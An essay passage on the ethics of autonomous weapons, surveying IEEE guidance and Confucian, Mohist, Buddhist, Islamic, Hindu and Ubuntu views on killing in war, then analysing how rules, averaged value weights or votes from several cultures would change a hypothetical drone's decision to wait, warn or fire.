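Professional codes usually govern how members behave much more than what they build. The IEEE committee calls this a loophole and wants the codes to cover members' choice to work on technologies that threaten humanity. It also says associations should give members somewhere to ask whether their work breaks humanitarian or human rights law. Engineers, it adds, should find out who is funding a project, what it is for and how somebody might foreseeably misuse it.

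These recommendations would be the easiest for the IEEE to carry out, because it controls its own code of conduct but not armies. A code would have limited force, since an association can expel members but cannot stop a company from making drones. It could still help an engineer who wants to refuse a task by showing that the objection is professional and not merely personal.

The committee says that an engineer may be able to justify work on weapons that support human decisions. This is hard to apply to software, because a program that helps a pilot recognise a lorry can also help a drone select one as a target without the pilot, perhaps after a small update. The engineer should consider that update as part of the duty to consider foreseeable misuse, but the committee does not indicate how likely the misuse must be before the work becomes wrong. An engineer in a country under attack may also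 think it would be worse to refuse the work.

### Looking beyond Western ethics

The IEEE's *Classical Ethics in A/IS*, the chapter on ethical traditions, criticises the dominance of Western ethics in the design of autonomous and intelligent systems. Its committee draws on the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who argues that standards are never neutral, a criticism that also applies to the IEEE's own standards. A standard for responsible innovation determines who counts as a responsible innovator. If it rests on liberal democratic values, engineers who follow conflicting local values may be shut out of international research.

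The committee defends Western ethics on the grounds that liberal values arose from conflicts between cultures and are meant to accommodate many differences. It also warns against treating thousands of years of separate Western ideas as one body of thought. It is much less careful with Buddhism, which it presents as a single doctrine.

According to the committee, an action's moral worth in Buddhist ethics depends on whether it leads towards liberation, a state free from suffering and from passions such as anger and desire. In this view, the self has no independent existence and consists of connected physical and mental parts. The committee recommends using the Buddhist idea of "proper relationships" alongside Western methods to express ethical statements in relational rather than absolute terms.

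A weapons designer could do very little with this. Arkin's governor needs conditions that are true or false, such as "the target is near a hospital", and the committee gives no example of a relational condition. A designer could try to have the machine minimise suffering, but it would then need a measure of how much suffering a farmer's death causes compared with a rocket crew's escape, which is the question of value weights again. The chapter also does not address whether Buddhist teaching permits killing in war at all, which a designer would have to settle first.

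The committee's discussion of Ubuntu, a tradition from sub-Saharan Africa, starts from the idea that a person is a person through other people. The main question about a machine is how it affects the community around it. The committee found little or no research on Ubuntu and intelligent machines, so it recommends more. It also recommends that designers work closely with users and "target communities" to make sure a system meets their needs.

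That instruction is practical for someone designing a school or clinic system, where the users and the people affected largely want the same thing. A weapon's users are soldiers, and the people most affected, who may live in the village under attack, want something different. A drone could protect one community by killing members of another, and the committee offers no way to decide between them.

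The Japanese tradition of Shinto attributes spirits to natural things, such as rivers and trees, and to made things, such as robots. The committee thinks this helps explain Japan's relaxed attitude towards robots. It recommends exploring Shinto as an example of how a culture can combine old values with new technology, but adds that the example may not apply directly elsewhere. Its discussion of Shinto gives designers no guidance on when a robot may use force.

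The committee names Confucianism among the traditions it wants to include but makes no recommendation about it. Islamic and Hindu thought are missing from its list. The chapter does not discuss weapons, and the 2016 weapons chapter does not mention any of these traditions. The weapons committee relies on humanitarian law, human rights and values such as dignity and fairness. Writers who want to connect non-Western traditions to weapons have to supply the argument themselves. One of them is Chmielewski, whose article starts from the IEEE's guidance.

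### Whose norms to build in

Another chapter of the first version, on embedding values, comes closer to a method. It treats a machine's values as mostly specific to a community and a task. It recommends that designers identify the norms of the community the machine affects, build them in, and then check whether the machine's behaviour fits them. The IEEE warns that the norms may conflict and that it is unclear how to turn them into software.

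A weapon exposes an ambiguity in this method, because the IEEE sometimes refers to the community that uses the machine and sometimes to the one it affects. The designers may find that army officers would accept a low value of $k$ in wartime but that people in the village reject the drone entirely, and they cannot build in both answers. The weapons committee avoids this conflict, at least for attacks on people, by leaving the decision to a human operator, though that operator will normally belong to the army.

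### Rules that a program could follow

The most technical part of the classical ethics chapter discusses ethical theories that a programmer could use. The chapter's IEEE committee thinks the best theories for simple machines are deontological ones, which start from duties that programmers can turn into rules, and teleological ones, which judge actions by their consequences. It considers most other modern approaches too centred on human beings. Although the committee earlier criticises the dominance of Western ethics, it bases its programming advice on familiar Western theories, using Kant to illustrate deontology.

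The committee describes a formal system for duties, in which a program derives further rules from a few basic ones, called axioms. Such a system can be decidable, meaning the program can always work out whether an action is allowed, and consistent, meaning it never derives contradictory rules. The committee concludes that a machine with such a system would never have moral doubts. But the system would only remove doubt about the rules, and a drone could still be unable to tell whether a person on the road is holding a rifle.

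The committee recognises a related weakness. Many formal systems make a closed-world assumption, which means that they treat whatever they do not know as false. Let $K$ be everything the drone knows, and let $c$ be the statement "there is a child in the house". The assumption is

$$K \nvdash c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \neg c,$$

where $K \nvdash c$ means that the drone cannot derive $c$ from what it knows. At the village road, the drone cannot derive that a child is inside, so it concludes that there is no child and goes ahead with the attack. Arkin's governor has the same flaw.

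A designer could instead require the drone to prove $\neg c$ before it fires. The drone would then hold fire at the village road, but also beside almost every other building, because it could rarely prove that one was empty. Many people would accept that in a village, but an army might not accept it for a building that enemy troops have held for months.

The committee concludes that closed-world systems can represent an ideal moral framework but cannot handle real tasks. It suggests having the machine compare each new situation with similar past cases, though this requires a collection of cases whose verdicts people trust.

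A machine that judges consequences has to predict them and decide whom they are good or bad for. The committee suggests that separate software agents could represent conflicting interests, or that a central program could assess the overall result for everybody. In the road example, one agent might represent the villagers and another the troops who would face the rockets. The designers would still have to choose a rule for resolving conflicts between the agents.

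Despite this advice, the committee denies that machines can be moral in the way people are. It says machines follow rules without understanding them, and that trying to build true morality into them is dangerous because people would expect too much of them. Arkin could accept most of this, since he does not claim that his robot understands or feels anything. The warning applies more to the people who use such a weapon, because they might supervise it less carefully if its makers call it ethical.

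### From guidance to standards

P7000, the first standards project that the guidance inspired, became IEEE 7000-2021. The IEEE described the draft as a process that engineers could follow to reduce ethical risks for their organisations, users and other stakeholders. The standard includes a procedure for eliciting values, which is also an aim of value-sensitive design. It is more practical than the chapter on classical ethics because it gives a design team steps to follow without needing to know anything about Ubuntu or Buddhism.

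A process cannot guarantee that the right people take part. A company designing a hospital robot can invite patients and nurses to a meeting, but an army designing a drone cannot easily invite villagers in enemy territory, and it may not know which villages the drone will fly over. If the design team consults only officers and engineers, it can follow every step and still collect only one side's values.

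Work on weapons continued in separate groups under the IEEE Standards Association. An independent group produced *Ethical and technical challenges in the development, use, and governance of autonomous weapons systems* in 2021. A successor group wrote *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), which deals with autonomous and intelligent systems for military use. The framework is meant to help people identify the technical requirements a system must meet to comply with the law, and work out which humans are responsible at each stage of the system's life.

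Covering the whole life of a weapon is a sensible response to the jammed link. If nobody can intervene during the attack, the important human decisions are the earlier ones about training data, tests, areas of use and launch. But if armies treat those decisions as a substitute for control over each individual attack, which the 2016 committee insisted on, the requirement is weaker than the committee's.

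The 2024 framework is a white paper, so it does not set requirements for weapons to meet. The IEEE's catalogue lists no active standards from the group and no current projects to write any. A government buying drones therefore cannot ask the maker to certify that they meet a standard from the group.

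## What non-Western traditions say about killing in war

In *Ethical Autonomous Weapons? Practical, Required Functions* (2018), Philip Chmielewski argues that autonomous weapons used in offensive combat need further ethical evaluation. He cites the IEEE's guidance and the Future of Life Institute's AI principles as recent signs of how much this matters. Riebe and colleagues describe his article as an attempt to incorporate non-Western values. Chmielewski is a Jesuit priest who holds a chair in engineering ethics. His Loyola Marymount University page mentions research projects in East Asia and work on a framework for international engineering ethics.

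Riebe and colleagues discuss the article in one sentence, which doesn't name any tradition or any function, meaning something a weapon must be able to do, such as recognise surrender. An engineer would need both, and only some ethical demands can be translated into functions. "Spare those who surrender" is a rule about the target, so a programmer could add it to the prohibitions in Arkin's governor. "Kill only with compassion" is a demand on whoever does the killing, so either the machine would have to be capable of compassion or the demand would have to apply to the people who launch it.

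### Confucian and Mohist thought

The third-century BCE Confucian philosopher Xunzi wrote that a good king's army does not kill the old or the weak, trample crops or massacre the people of a city. It spares enemies who submit and kills those who resist. Because it has come to punish the leaders who caused disorder, it leaves the common people alone unless they defend those leaders.

Most of this agrees with the law of war and would be fairly easy to write as rules. The last condition is looser than the law if "defend" includes hiding someone. The law of war still protects a family that lets a rocket crew sleep in its house, although the house may become a target.

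Mencius, an earlier Confucian, was much stricter. He claimed that Confucius and two other sages would not have killed one innocent person even to gain an empire. This is hard to reconcile with launching the drone in the earlier calculation when $k = 2$, since the army would launch it for a military gain, knowing that civilians would die.

Mencius also thought that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and that somebody without this feeling would not be human. He considered the feeling the beginning of benevolence, which a ruler needs to govern well. A drone that followed a rule to break off its attack whenever it detected a child would keep that child as safe as a compassionate pilot would. The pilot's compassion matters more in cases that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a man on the road carrying something wrapped in a blanket.

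The Mohists, followers of the fifth-century BCE thinker Mozi and rivals of the Confucians, judged policies by the benefit and harm to everyone, without favouring their own family or state. They argued in the *Mozi*, their collected writings, that killing ten people is ten times as bad as killing one, and killing a hundred is a hundred times as bad. They complained that rulers who would execute a murderer still praised attacks on whole states. This way of counting deaths is close to a value weight, but the Mohists used it to condemn offensive war altogether.

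The Mohists did not condemn weapons. In one story, Mozi walks for ten days and nights to stop the state of Chu from attacking the state of Song with ladders built by the engineer Gongshu Ban. The two men act out the siege using a belt as the city wall, and Gongshu runs out of ways to attack while Mozi still has defenses left. In another story, Gongshu makes a wooden bird that flies for three days. Mozi says that a carpenter who makes a linchpin for a cart shows more skill, because the linchpin is useful to people. A Mohist might therefore accept a gun that shoots down missiles but reject a drone sent to hunt for targets in another country.

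Confucians and Mohists disagreed about enemies who run away. In 638 BCE, the Duke of Song refused to attack an army while it was crossing a river and lost the battle. He explained that a gentleman does not wound a man twice or take grey-haired prisoners. His minister answered that a ruler who did not want to wound the enemy should have surrendered. Confucian scholars were divided about the duke, and one early commentary compared him to the sage King Wen.

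The Mohists rejected this kind of restraint. They argued that two good armies would have no reason to fight, and that if the enemy is cruel, anyone who escapes will go on to hurt other people. If the man on the village road dropped the long object and ran, a drone that followed the duke's rule would let him go, while a Mohist who believed he belonged to a rocket crew might want the drone to fire. The law of war is closer to the Mohist view, because it allows attacks on fighters who are retreating but have not surrendered.

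Later Mohists also defended the execution of robbers by arguing that "killing robbers is not killing people", even though robbers are people. Xunzi criticised this as a confusion about names. Targeting software could cause a similar confusion, because once it has labelled someone a fighter, its operators may easily forget that the label was a guess about a person.

### Buddhist thought

The first Buddhist precept is to refrain from killing living beings, and early Buddhist texts make no exception for soldiers. In a discourse from the Pali canon, the scriptures of the Theravada school, a warrior asks the Buddha whether men who die fighting go to heaven. The Buddha avoids the question twice, then answers that such a man goes to hell because he dies with his mind set on killing others.

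A strict Theravada Buddhist would therefore object to the attack on the village road even if the man were certainly a fighter, so better sensors could not resolve the objection. This objection conflicts with the law of war less than it might seem to, because the law limits attacks but never requires an army to make one.

The school's commentators listed five conditions for someone to count as a killer: there is a living being, the killer knows this, the killer intends its death, the killer acts, and the being dies. A drone has no knowledge or intention in the sense they meant, so it can't be the killer. But the commentators also counted giving an order and setting a trap as ways to kill. The monastic code discusses a monk who digs a pit for whoever falls into it. If a person falls in and dies, the monk has committed one of the four offences that end his life as a monk.

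The pit is a good model for an autonomous weapon, since the monk does not know who the victim will be and need not be there when the victim dies. A Buddhist could use it to answer Sparrow's argument that nobody could be blamed for what such a weapon does. The comparison is less exact for a commander who wants the drone to kill only fighters, because the monk is content for anyone to die. How much the commander is to blame for a farmer's death would depend on what he knew about the drone and the road.

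The Indian monk Vasubandhu, who probably lived in the fourth or fifth century, held that when soldiers go to war with a common aim, each shares the guilt for every killing. He included soldiers who were forced to fight, unless they had resolved not to kill even to save their own lives. On this view, a pilot cannot escape guilt by leaving the final choice to the software.

Some texts of Mahayana Buddhism, which is now strongest in East Asia and the Himalayas, also allow killing in rare cases. In the best known, a ship's captain, who is the Buddha in an earlier life, learns that a robber on board plans to murder five hundred merchants. He kills the robber to save the merchants and to keep the robber from going to hell for murdering them. The captain expects to suffer in hell himself for the killing.

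The first reason for the killing, which compares five hundred deaths with one, would be easy to program into a machine, but the captain's state of mind would be hard to program. He cares about the man he kills and is ready to suffer for killing him, whereas Arkin considers it an advantage that a robot has no need to protect itself. The captain is also certain of the robber's plan, while the drone has a probability of 0.71 and has detected no wrongdoing by the man.

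Another Mahayana work, the Satyaka sutra, is closer to a code of war. It tells a king to try friendship, favours and intimidation before he fights. If he must fight, he should try to take the enemy alive, and he should not burn houses or destroy fruit trees or water supplies. The demand to try to take the enemy alive is stricter than the law of war, which most lawyers think does not require an army to capture people it may lawfully kill. A drone that can only fire, wait or warn cannot capture anyone, so an engineer who took this demand seriously would have to build a different machine.

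Buddhist texts also show the risk of extracting value weights from a tradition. In the *Mahavamsa*, a Sri Lankan chronicle, King Dutthagamani regrets the many deaths in his war against a Tamil king. Enlightened monks comfort him by saying that he has killed only one and a half people. They count someone who had taken the five Buddhist precepts as one, someone who had only taken refuge in Buddhism as a half, and the rest as no more than animals. A designer who turned this passage into numbers would give most enemy lives a weight close to zero. Many Buddhists would say that the passage contradicts the Buddha's teaching, but a designer looking for "Buddhist values" would find it in a respected text.

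### Islamic law on who may be killed

Muhammadin (2020) explains in *Islamic Laws of War and International Humanitarian Law* that classical Islamic scholars covered the laws of war in chapters of large legal works and in separate books. They counted jihad, which includes but is not limited to armed fighting, among the most valued acts of worship. The ICRC's *Islamic law and the right to life in armed conflict* (2026) describes Islamic law as a comprehensive system of its own. Some of its rules resemble the law of war, while its emphasis on due process, intention and moral accountability often resembles human rights law.

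*Manufacturing of fully autonomous weapons and their use in the war* (Majid, 2025) sets out Islamic rules on who may be killed in war. Majid is a researcher at Pakistan's Council of Islamic Ideology, which advises the government on Islamic law. He begins with a verse of the Quran that tells Muslims to fight those who fight them and not to go too far. Jurists concluded from this verse and from reports about the Prophet Muhammad that soldiers may not kill children, women, old people, the insane or worshippers who take no part in the fighting. One commentary Majid quotes also forbids mutilation, as well as burning trees or killing animals without good reason.

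Majid draws on al-Shaybani, an eighth-century jurist who wrote about war more than eight hundred years before Hugo Grotius, the Dutch lawyer often called the father of international law. Al-Shaybani relates that the Prophet objected to the killing of a woman because she had not been fighting, and sent word to his general Khalid not to kill children or hired workers. Majid infers that people may be killed only because they are fighting, and not for unbelief alone, because unbelief is a matter between a person and God.

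Classical Muslim jurists disagreed about whether enemies could be killed because they were able to fight or because they were unbelievers. Ibn Rushd, the twelfth-century Spanish philosopher known in Europe as Averroes, traced their disputes about hermits, old people and peasants to this question. Jurists who cited the ability to fight spared people who could not or usually would not fight, and he gave peasants and hired workers as examples. Those who cited unbelief allowed far fewer exceptions.

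The farmer on the village road is a grown man, so his life could depend on which jurists the designers followed. Under the view that Majid defends, he is protected as long as he is not fighting. Under the other view, he might be a lawful target even if the drone identified him with certainty as a farmer. The law of war protects him whichever view the designers followed, because it covers all civilians rather than only listed groups.

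Some of these rules are hard for a sensor to apply. The commentary Majid quotes protects old men who don't fight and have no "opinion", meaning they don't advise the enemy about the war. A camera may be able to estimate a man's age, but it can't detect whether he has advised the enemy.

Classical Islamic law allowed much more in sieges than modern law does. Al-Shaybani let armies burn or flood an enemy's fort, bombard it with catapults, and cut off or poison its water. If women or children inside died, the attackers owed nothing. The modern law of war bans poison outright. Majid adds that jurists permitted such attacks only if the army had no other way to win and intended to hit only the fighters. The condition about intention also applied when Muslim merchants or prisoners were among the enemy.

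### Muslim writers on autonomous weapons

Majid bases one of his arguments against autonomous weapons on this condition. He argues that a person firing a catapult at a fort can intend to kill only the fighters inside, but a robot cannot intend anything. He concludes that Muslims may not use autonomous weapons in war, since these weapons also remove the distinction between combatants and noncombatants.

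Muhammad and Rahmani (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons without Responsibility*, reach a similar conclusion from legal capacity. In Islamic law, a person is answerable for an act only if they have reason, will and intention. Punishment, blood money, compensation and sin all require an act that can be attributed to such a person. They argue that because a weapon cannot sin, repent or be punished, nobody can be held responsible for the death when it selects a target by itself. They consider this unlawful because Islamic law requires whoever carries out a military action to be known and accountable. They also think that offensive use is incompatible with the devotional character of jihad.

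Both arguments have the same weakness. A catapult has no intention or legal capacity either, and al-Shaybani still allowed it because the people who aimed it had both. Muhammad and Rahmani partly anticipate this when they define an autonomous weapon, noting that a bullet is also beyond human control once fired but does not decide anything. That leaves open why a decision by the software should break the link between the death and the person who launched the weapon. Wood's reply that the commander is the attacker would also apply here.

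The catapult example supports a better version of the argument. The crew did not know who was standing behind the wall, but they had chosen the fort and had good reason to think it was full of fighters. A commander who sends a drone against a trench held by enemy soldiers can have the same intention. A commander would find it much harder to claim that intention after sending the drone along a road where nineteen out of twenty people with long objects are civilians. Requiring right intention therefore limits where a commander may use the weapon, and people can check whether the requirement was met by asking what the commander knew.

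Muhammad and Rahmani accept that autonomous weapons may be lawful for defending civilians and military installations. This makes sense for a gun that shoots down missiles. But a machine that guards a base by shooting at people lacks legal capacity just as much as one that attacks, so their argument seems to rule out some of the defensive uses they accept.

They also rely on distinction, proportionality and other principles that Islamic law shares with the law of war. They add that Muslims would have to respect these principles even if their own law did not contain them, because Muslim states have joined the Geneva Conventions and Islam requires people to keep their agreements. The same reasoning would settle the conflict over poison, at least for states that have signed treaties against it. Rahmani advises the ICRC in Pakistan on Islamic law, which may explain why the article looks for agreement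 between the two systems. The argument from promises is still strong, because it does not depend on how anyone interprets the classical siege rules.

Majid disagrees more clearly with Muhammad and Rahmani about whether Muslims may build such weapons. The main text is a verse of the Quran that commands Muslims to prepare whatever "power" they can against their enemies. The Prophet explained "power" as shooting, which in his time meant archery. Most commentators think the verse covers every effective weapon of every age. A minority read the word *min* in the verse as "some of", and conclude that a state does its duty if it has enough weapons to deter attack. Muhammad and Rahmani report that some scholars think Muslims have a collective duty to make autonomous weapons once these are widespread. The Egyptian scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi took the same position on nuclear and biological weapons, which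 he thought Muslims must make but may not use.

Majid prefers the majority's interpretation but rejects this conclusion. He asks why the Prophet mentioned archery when the catapult was more powerful and the Prophet had used one against the town of Ta'if. He answers that catapults have a secondary place in the command because jurists allow them only in special cases, while a weapon that nobody may lawfully use in any war has no place in it. He puts autonomous weapons in this last group and concludes that Muslims may not make them.

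This conclusion depends on the claim that autonomous weapons have no lawful use. If Muhammad and Rahmani are right that defensive use can be lawful, then by Majid's reasoning a state may build autonomous weapons for limited purposes, as it may build catapults.

Other writers draw on different parts of Islamic law. Saputra and Daipon (2026), in *Autonomous Warfare and Moral Dilemmas*, use criminal law, the purposes of Islamic law, and its principles of responsibility and intention. Hameed and Atta examine drones and AI weapons in light of the Prophet's life and consider whether such weapons could be ethically regulated under certain conditions. A Persian-language article finds the proliferation of autonomous offensive weapons unlawful on the basis of the Quran, the traditions and reason, three of the four sources that Shia jurists recognise. It does not claim support from the fourth, the consensus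 of jurists, because earlier jurists left no explicit text on the subject.

Al-Shaybani's writings predate autonomous weapons, so modern writers have to argue by analogy. They agree more about attacking with these weapons than about owning them, and a government that wanted a religious justification for building them could find one.

### Hindu texts

The *Laws of Manu*, a Sanskrit legal work from roughly two thousand years ago, lists people whom a warrior must not kill. They include anyone who joins their palms, says "I am yours", sits down or has loose hair. The list also covers people who are asleep, unarmed, badly wounded, frightened or running away, and those who are only watching or already fighting somebody else. Another verse bans concealed, barbed, poisoned and burning weapons.

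Manu's rules are much stricter than the law of war, which lets an army attack enemy soldiers while they sleep or retreat. On the village road, the drone has been estimating the probability that the man is a fighter, but under Manu's rules he is protected even if he is one, as long as he is standing there and not fighting. The drone would need to recognise only what he is doing, which is often easier with a camera than working out which side he belongs to. However, an army that followed the rules would lose most of the military advantage of a surprise attack.

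The *Arthashastra*, a manual of government attributed to the minister Kautilya, recommends assassination, poison and deception against an enemy, but it tells soldiers storming a fort to spare people who have surrendered, thrown down their weapons or turned away. Ancient India had at least two bodies of advice for kings, and they agreed mainly on sparing enemies who could no longer fight.

The *Mahabharata*, an epic about a war between two sets of cousins, is partly about what happens when warriors break the rules of war. Before the battle, both sides agree to fight only their equals and to spare drummers, the men who bring up weapons, and anyone who has left the ranks. The heroes win by breaking several of these rules, often on the advice of the god Krishna. Readers have long argued about whether the justice of their cause excuses this.

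One episode in the poem resembles the problem of a weapon that cannot be recalled. After the main battle, the warrior Ashvatthaman kills his enemies in their sleep and then releases an enormously powerful weapon. Arjuna, the greatest archer on the other side, releases a similar weapon to stop it. Two sages beg both men to withdraw their weapons. Arjuna can do this because he has mastered himself, but Ashvatthaman cannot and redirects his weapon at the unborn children of Arjuna's family. In the poem, the ability to recall a weapon depends on its user's character. Whether the V2U drone can be recalled depends on whether its makers included a radio, though somebody still had to decide that a drone without one was good enough to launch.

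In the *Bhagavad Gita*, a part of the epic set just before the fighting starts, Arjuna does not want to kill his relatives. Krishna tells him to do his duty as a warrior without anger and without wanting the rewards. This requires Arjuna to overcome feelings that he has, and the duty is his because he belongs to the warrior class. A machine may seem to meet the demand better than any person could, since it has no anger, as Arkin points out, and wants nothing. But it therefore has no such feelings to overcome, and nobody has suggested that a drone has a warrior's duty.

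Modern Indians have drawn opposite conclusions from this dialogue. Bal Gangadhar Tilak, a leader of the independence movement, read it as a call to act in the world, by force if necessary. Mohandas Gandhi read the battlefield as a symbol of the struggle inside each person and thought that no one truly free of selfish desire would kill. An engineer who followed Tilak might build a weapon that fights more calmly than a human soldier, which a follower of Gandhi would refuse to do.

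### Ubuntu

The word "ubuntu" comes from southern Africa, and much of the written philosophy about it dates from the last few decades. Ubuntu thinkers have no ancient text comparable to Manu's list. South Africa's Constitutional Court gave the idea legal force in 1995, when several judges cited ubuntu in the decision that abolished the death penalty.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has turned ubuntu into a fairly exact theory. In his view, people deserve respect because they can share a way of life with others and care about one another's good. Killing someone usually shows extreme disrespect for this capacity, but it can be permissible if necessary to stop that person from doing something comparably bad to others. This would cover shooting at a crew about to launch a rocket.

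On the village road, the drone has no evidence that the man is about to do anything, so Metz's theory gives a reason to warn him but no reason to fire. A warning treats the man as someone who can respond, and it leaves open the possibility of the two sides living together afterwards. The drone can warn him through a loudspeaker, but because the link is jammed, nobody on the other end can hear his answer.

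Some African philosophers disagree about who fully counts as a person. Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that people become persons gradually by taking part in a community, and that they can fail to become persons. Kwame Gyekye objected that people are persons from the start, with rights that the community must respect. In war, an army could use a crude version of Menkiti's idea to claim that enemies who terrorise a community have forfeited their standing as persons. That would misuse an argument about moral growth, but Gyekye's position is harder to misuse in this way.

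Explicit rules for war are easier to find in particular African customs. The Somali code *biri-ma-geydo*, meaning "spared from the spear", protects women, children, the elderly, guests and peace envoys, among others. A programmer could encode some of these rules. But the code is not an example of ubuntu, since Somalis are mostly Muslim and their customs did not come from southern Africa.

### Rules for sensors and demands on people

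These traditions overlap most clearly in protecting people who have stopped fighting. Xunzi, Manu and the *Arthashastra* all protect enemies who surrender, as the law of war does. This protection is also the best candidate for a required function in autonomous weapons, because people who surrender usually try to make it obvious.

Even this rule is hard to build into a weapon. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that an autonomous weapon detects people indirectly, by comparing sensor data with stored profiles made up of "proxy indicators", such as shapes or gestures, and that nobody evaluates the data before it uses force. Proxies for surrender vary from place to place. Joined palms are a plea for mercy in Manu's list but an everyday greeting in much of India today. A drone trained only on raised hands and white flags might fail to recognise a villager begging for his life in another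 way. Local knowledge would improve the software here, even if people disagreed about ethical theory.

When a machine cannot meet the demands these traditions place on a killer, most of the traditions can still apply them to the people who make, launch or order the weapon. Under the monastic code, the monk who dug the pit is to blame. Al-Shaybani's jurists ask what the catapult crew intended. It seems reasonable to ask the same of a commander, and an army could bar officers from launching a drone unless they can explain why they expect it to encounter only fighters.

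Compassion is harder to transfer in this way. The ship's captain killed one particular man whose situation he understood. A commander who launches a drone can care about the people in a village, but he does not know about the farmer who will walk into view twenty minutes later. If compassion means responding to the person in front of you, a commander who has lost contact with the drone cannot show it when the farmer appears, and nobody else can show it for him.

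### The label "non-Western"

Riebe and colleagues apply the label "non-Western values" to Chmielewski's article without saying what these values have in common. They probably share nothing that Western ethics lacks. For example, Western ethics also demands right intention, even though the law of war seems to leave it out. The Christian bishop Augustine wrote around 400 that the real evils of war are things like cruelty and the love of violence, which is closer to Majid's view than to a modern military lawyer's. Thomas Aquinas later made right intention one of his three conditions for a just war.

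Western and non-Western traditions also overlap too much to separate cleanly. Aquinas studied Aristotle with the help of Ibn Rushd's commentaries, and Gandhi's ideas about non-violence drew heavily on the Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy. States from every continent have joined the Geneva Conventions, and Muhammad and Rahmani treat them as promises that Muslims have made, not as a foreign code.

*Global AI Ethics* (2019) points out that moral frameworks vary a great deal within cultures as well as between them. It adds that a society's thinking about right and wrong includes its politics, history, law, customs and common sense as well as formal philosophy. Asking Pakistani villagers about drones would therefore reveal more about their views than reading al-Shaybani would.

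The one legitimate use of the label "non-Western" is to describe who has been missing from a discussion. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), in its summary of the IEEE's chapter on classical ethics, warns that the work of arguing for Buddhist, Ubuntu or Shinto perspectives may fall mostly on people from outside the West or people who are already marginalised. That is a fair complaint about committees, which can respond by inviting different people.

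Non-Western traditions disagree about whether to kill a fleeing fighter. Manu and the Duke of Song would spare him, while the Mohists would not. The instruction to "include non-Western values" is therefore nearly useless to an engineer, because it doesn't specify which tradition's rule to follow.

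## Methods for encoding the values of several cultures

An engineer who builds several traditions' values into a weapon needs a procedure for cases where those values conflict. The software can forbid whatever any tradition forbids, average the traditions' value weights, hold a vote among them, or learn people's preferences from surveys or text. There is no public evidence that any weapon in service uses one of these methods, so the examples apply them to the drone on the village road, which can wait, warn or fire. Groups A, B and C are invented and don't represent real cultures.

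### Forbidding whatever any tradition forbids

This method needs a list of prohibitions from each group, written as conditions that software can check. If $F_i$ is the list from group $i$, the combined list is

$$F = F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots \cup F_n,$$

and the drone may take an action only if nothing in $F$ forbids it. Arkin's governor could use such a list with little change, because it already checks each attack against a set of prohibitions.

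One method combines each group's list of forbidden actions and requires the drone to obey every list. Suppose Group A forbids attacks on anyone who isn't fighting, and Group B forbids attacks without a warning. If the drone sees a person on the road who is only standing beside a lorry, Group A's rule stops it from firing but lets it wait or warn. If the person aimed a rocket launcher, Group A's rule would no longer forbid an attack, but Group B's would still require a warning first. The combined list is more restrictive than either list alone, and adding a list can never permit an attack that another list forbids. If one of the lists is the law of war, no tradition's list can permit the drone to break it.

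If the program also includes the values of Group C, which believes that a guard must stop a suspected rocket crew before it can launch, the drone has no permitted action left. Group C requires it to fire and so forbids it to wait or warn, while Group A still forbids it to fire. Doing nothing counts as waiting, so that is forbidden too. The result depends on what the program does by default when every action is forbidden, and a programmer may have picked that default without thinking of it as an ethical choice.

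A designer could let prohibitions override obligations, as Arkin's governor does, and the drone would then hold fire. This is a sensible default, but it isn't neutral between the groups, because Group C loses every conflict of this kind and the troops it wanted to protect are left in danger.

The method also gives the strictest group a veto. If one tradition forbids all killing, as early Buddhist texts do, the drone never fires, whatever the other lists allow. Moderate lists can also rule out most attacks when combined. If each of ten groups forbade a fifth of all proposed attacks, independently of the others, the drone could carry out only $0.8^{10}$ of them, or about 11%. Real traditions overlap heavily, so the true figure would be higher. Still, an army required to combine lists this way has a reason to consult few traditions and to choose lenient ones.

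### Averaging the value weights

To average values, each group must give a number, such as $k$ for how many times worse it is to kill a civilian than to let a fighter go. In the earlier calculation, the drone fired if $k$ was below 2.5. Suppose Group A sets $k$ at 9, Group B at 2 and Group C at 1. The average is 4, so the drone holds fire.

But the designer could just as well average the firing thresholds that follow from these weights. Or the designer could ask each group how bad it is to let a fighter go compared with killing a civilian, which gives $1/k$ instead of $k$.

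| What the designer averages | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average | Equivalent $k$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, $k$ | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Hold fire |
| Threshold, $k/(k+1)$ | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.2 | Fire |
| Inverse weight, $1/k$ | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.9 | Fire |

Nobody has changed their mind between the rows. The person lives or dies according to how a programmer wrote down the same three opinions.

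Two other kinds of average, both reasonable, avoid part of this problem but lead to opposite decisions about whether to kill him. The geometric mean, here the cube root of $9 \times 2 \times 1$, gives the same answer for $k$ and $1/k$. It is about 2.6, so the drone narrowly holds fire. The median, or middle value, gives Group B's answer in every row, so the drone fires.

An advantage of the median is that exaggerating doesn't help. With an ordinary average of $k$, Group A could raise the result to 31 by reporting 90 instead of 9. Group C couldn't lower it nearly as much, because $k$ can't go below zero.

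A group with an absolute rule against killing civilians would have to report an infinite $k$. The ordinary average would then also be infinite, so the drone would never fire. If the designer averages $1/k$ instead, that group contributes zero, and with Groups B and C unchanged the result is equivalent to a $k$ of 2, so the drone fires. The choice of average therefore determines whether an absolute prohibition decides the outcome alone or is weighed with the other groups' values.

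Someone also has to decide how much weight each group gets. Giving every tradition equal weight requires deciding whether Theravada and Mahayana Buddhism are one tradition or two. Weighting by population would give a few large countries most of the influence. Some rules also don't supply a number. For example, Manu's rule protecting someone who is only watching depends on what the person is doing, so it sets no threshold for how probable it must be that he is a fighter.

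### Voting and the circle

Voting asks for less, because each group only has to rank the options. Suppose the groups rank them like this.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Wait | Warn | Fire |
| Group B | Warn | Fire | Wait |
| Group C | Fire | Wait | Warn |

Each of these rankings is understandable. Group A thinks the person is probably a farmer and that a warning might frighten him into running, which could look suspicious. Group B wants to give him a chance to leave, but considers doing nothing the worst option because rockets may be about to launch. Group C wants the drone to fire or, if it can't, to watch unseen rather than alert the crew.

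If the options are compared two at a time, groups A and C prefer waiting to warning, groups A and B prefer warning to firing, and groups B and C prefer firing to waiting. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and whatever the drone does, two of the three groups would prefer that it did something else. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

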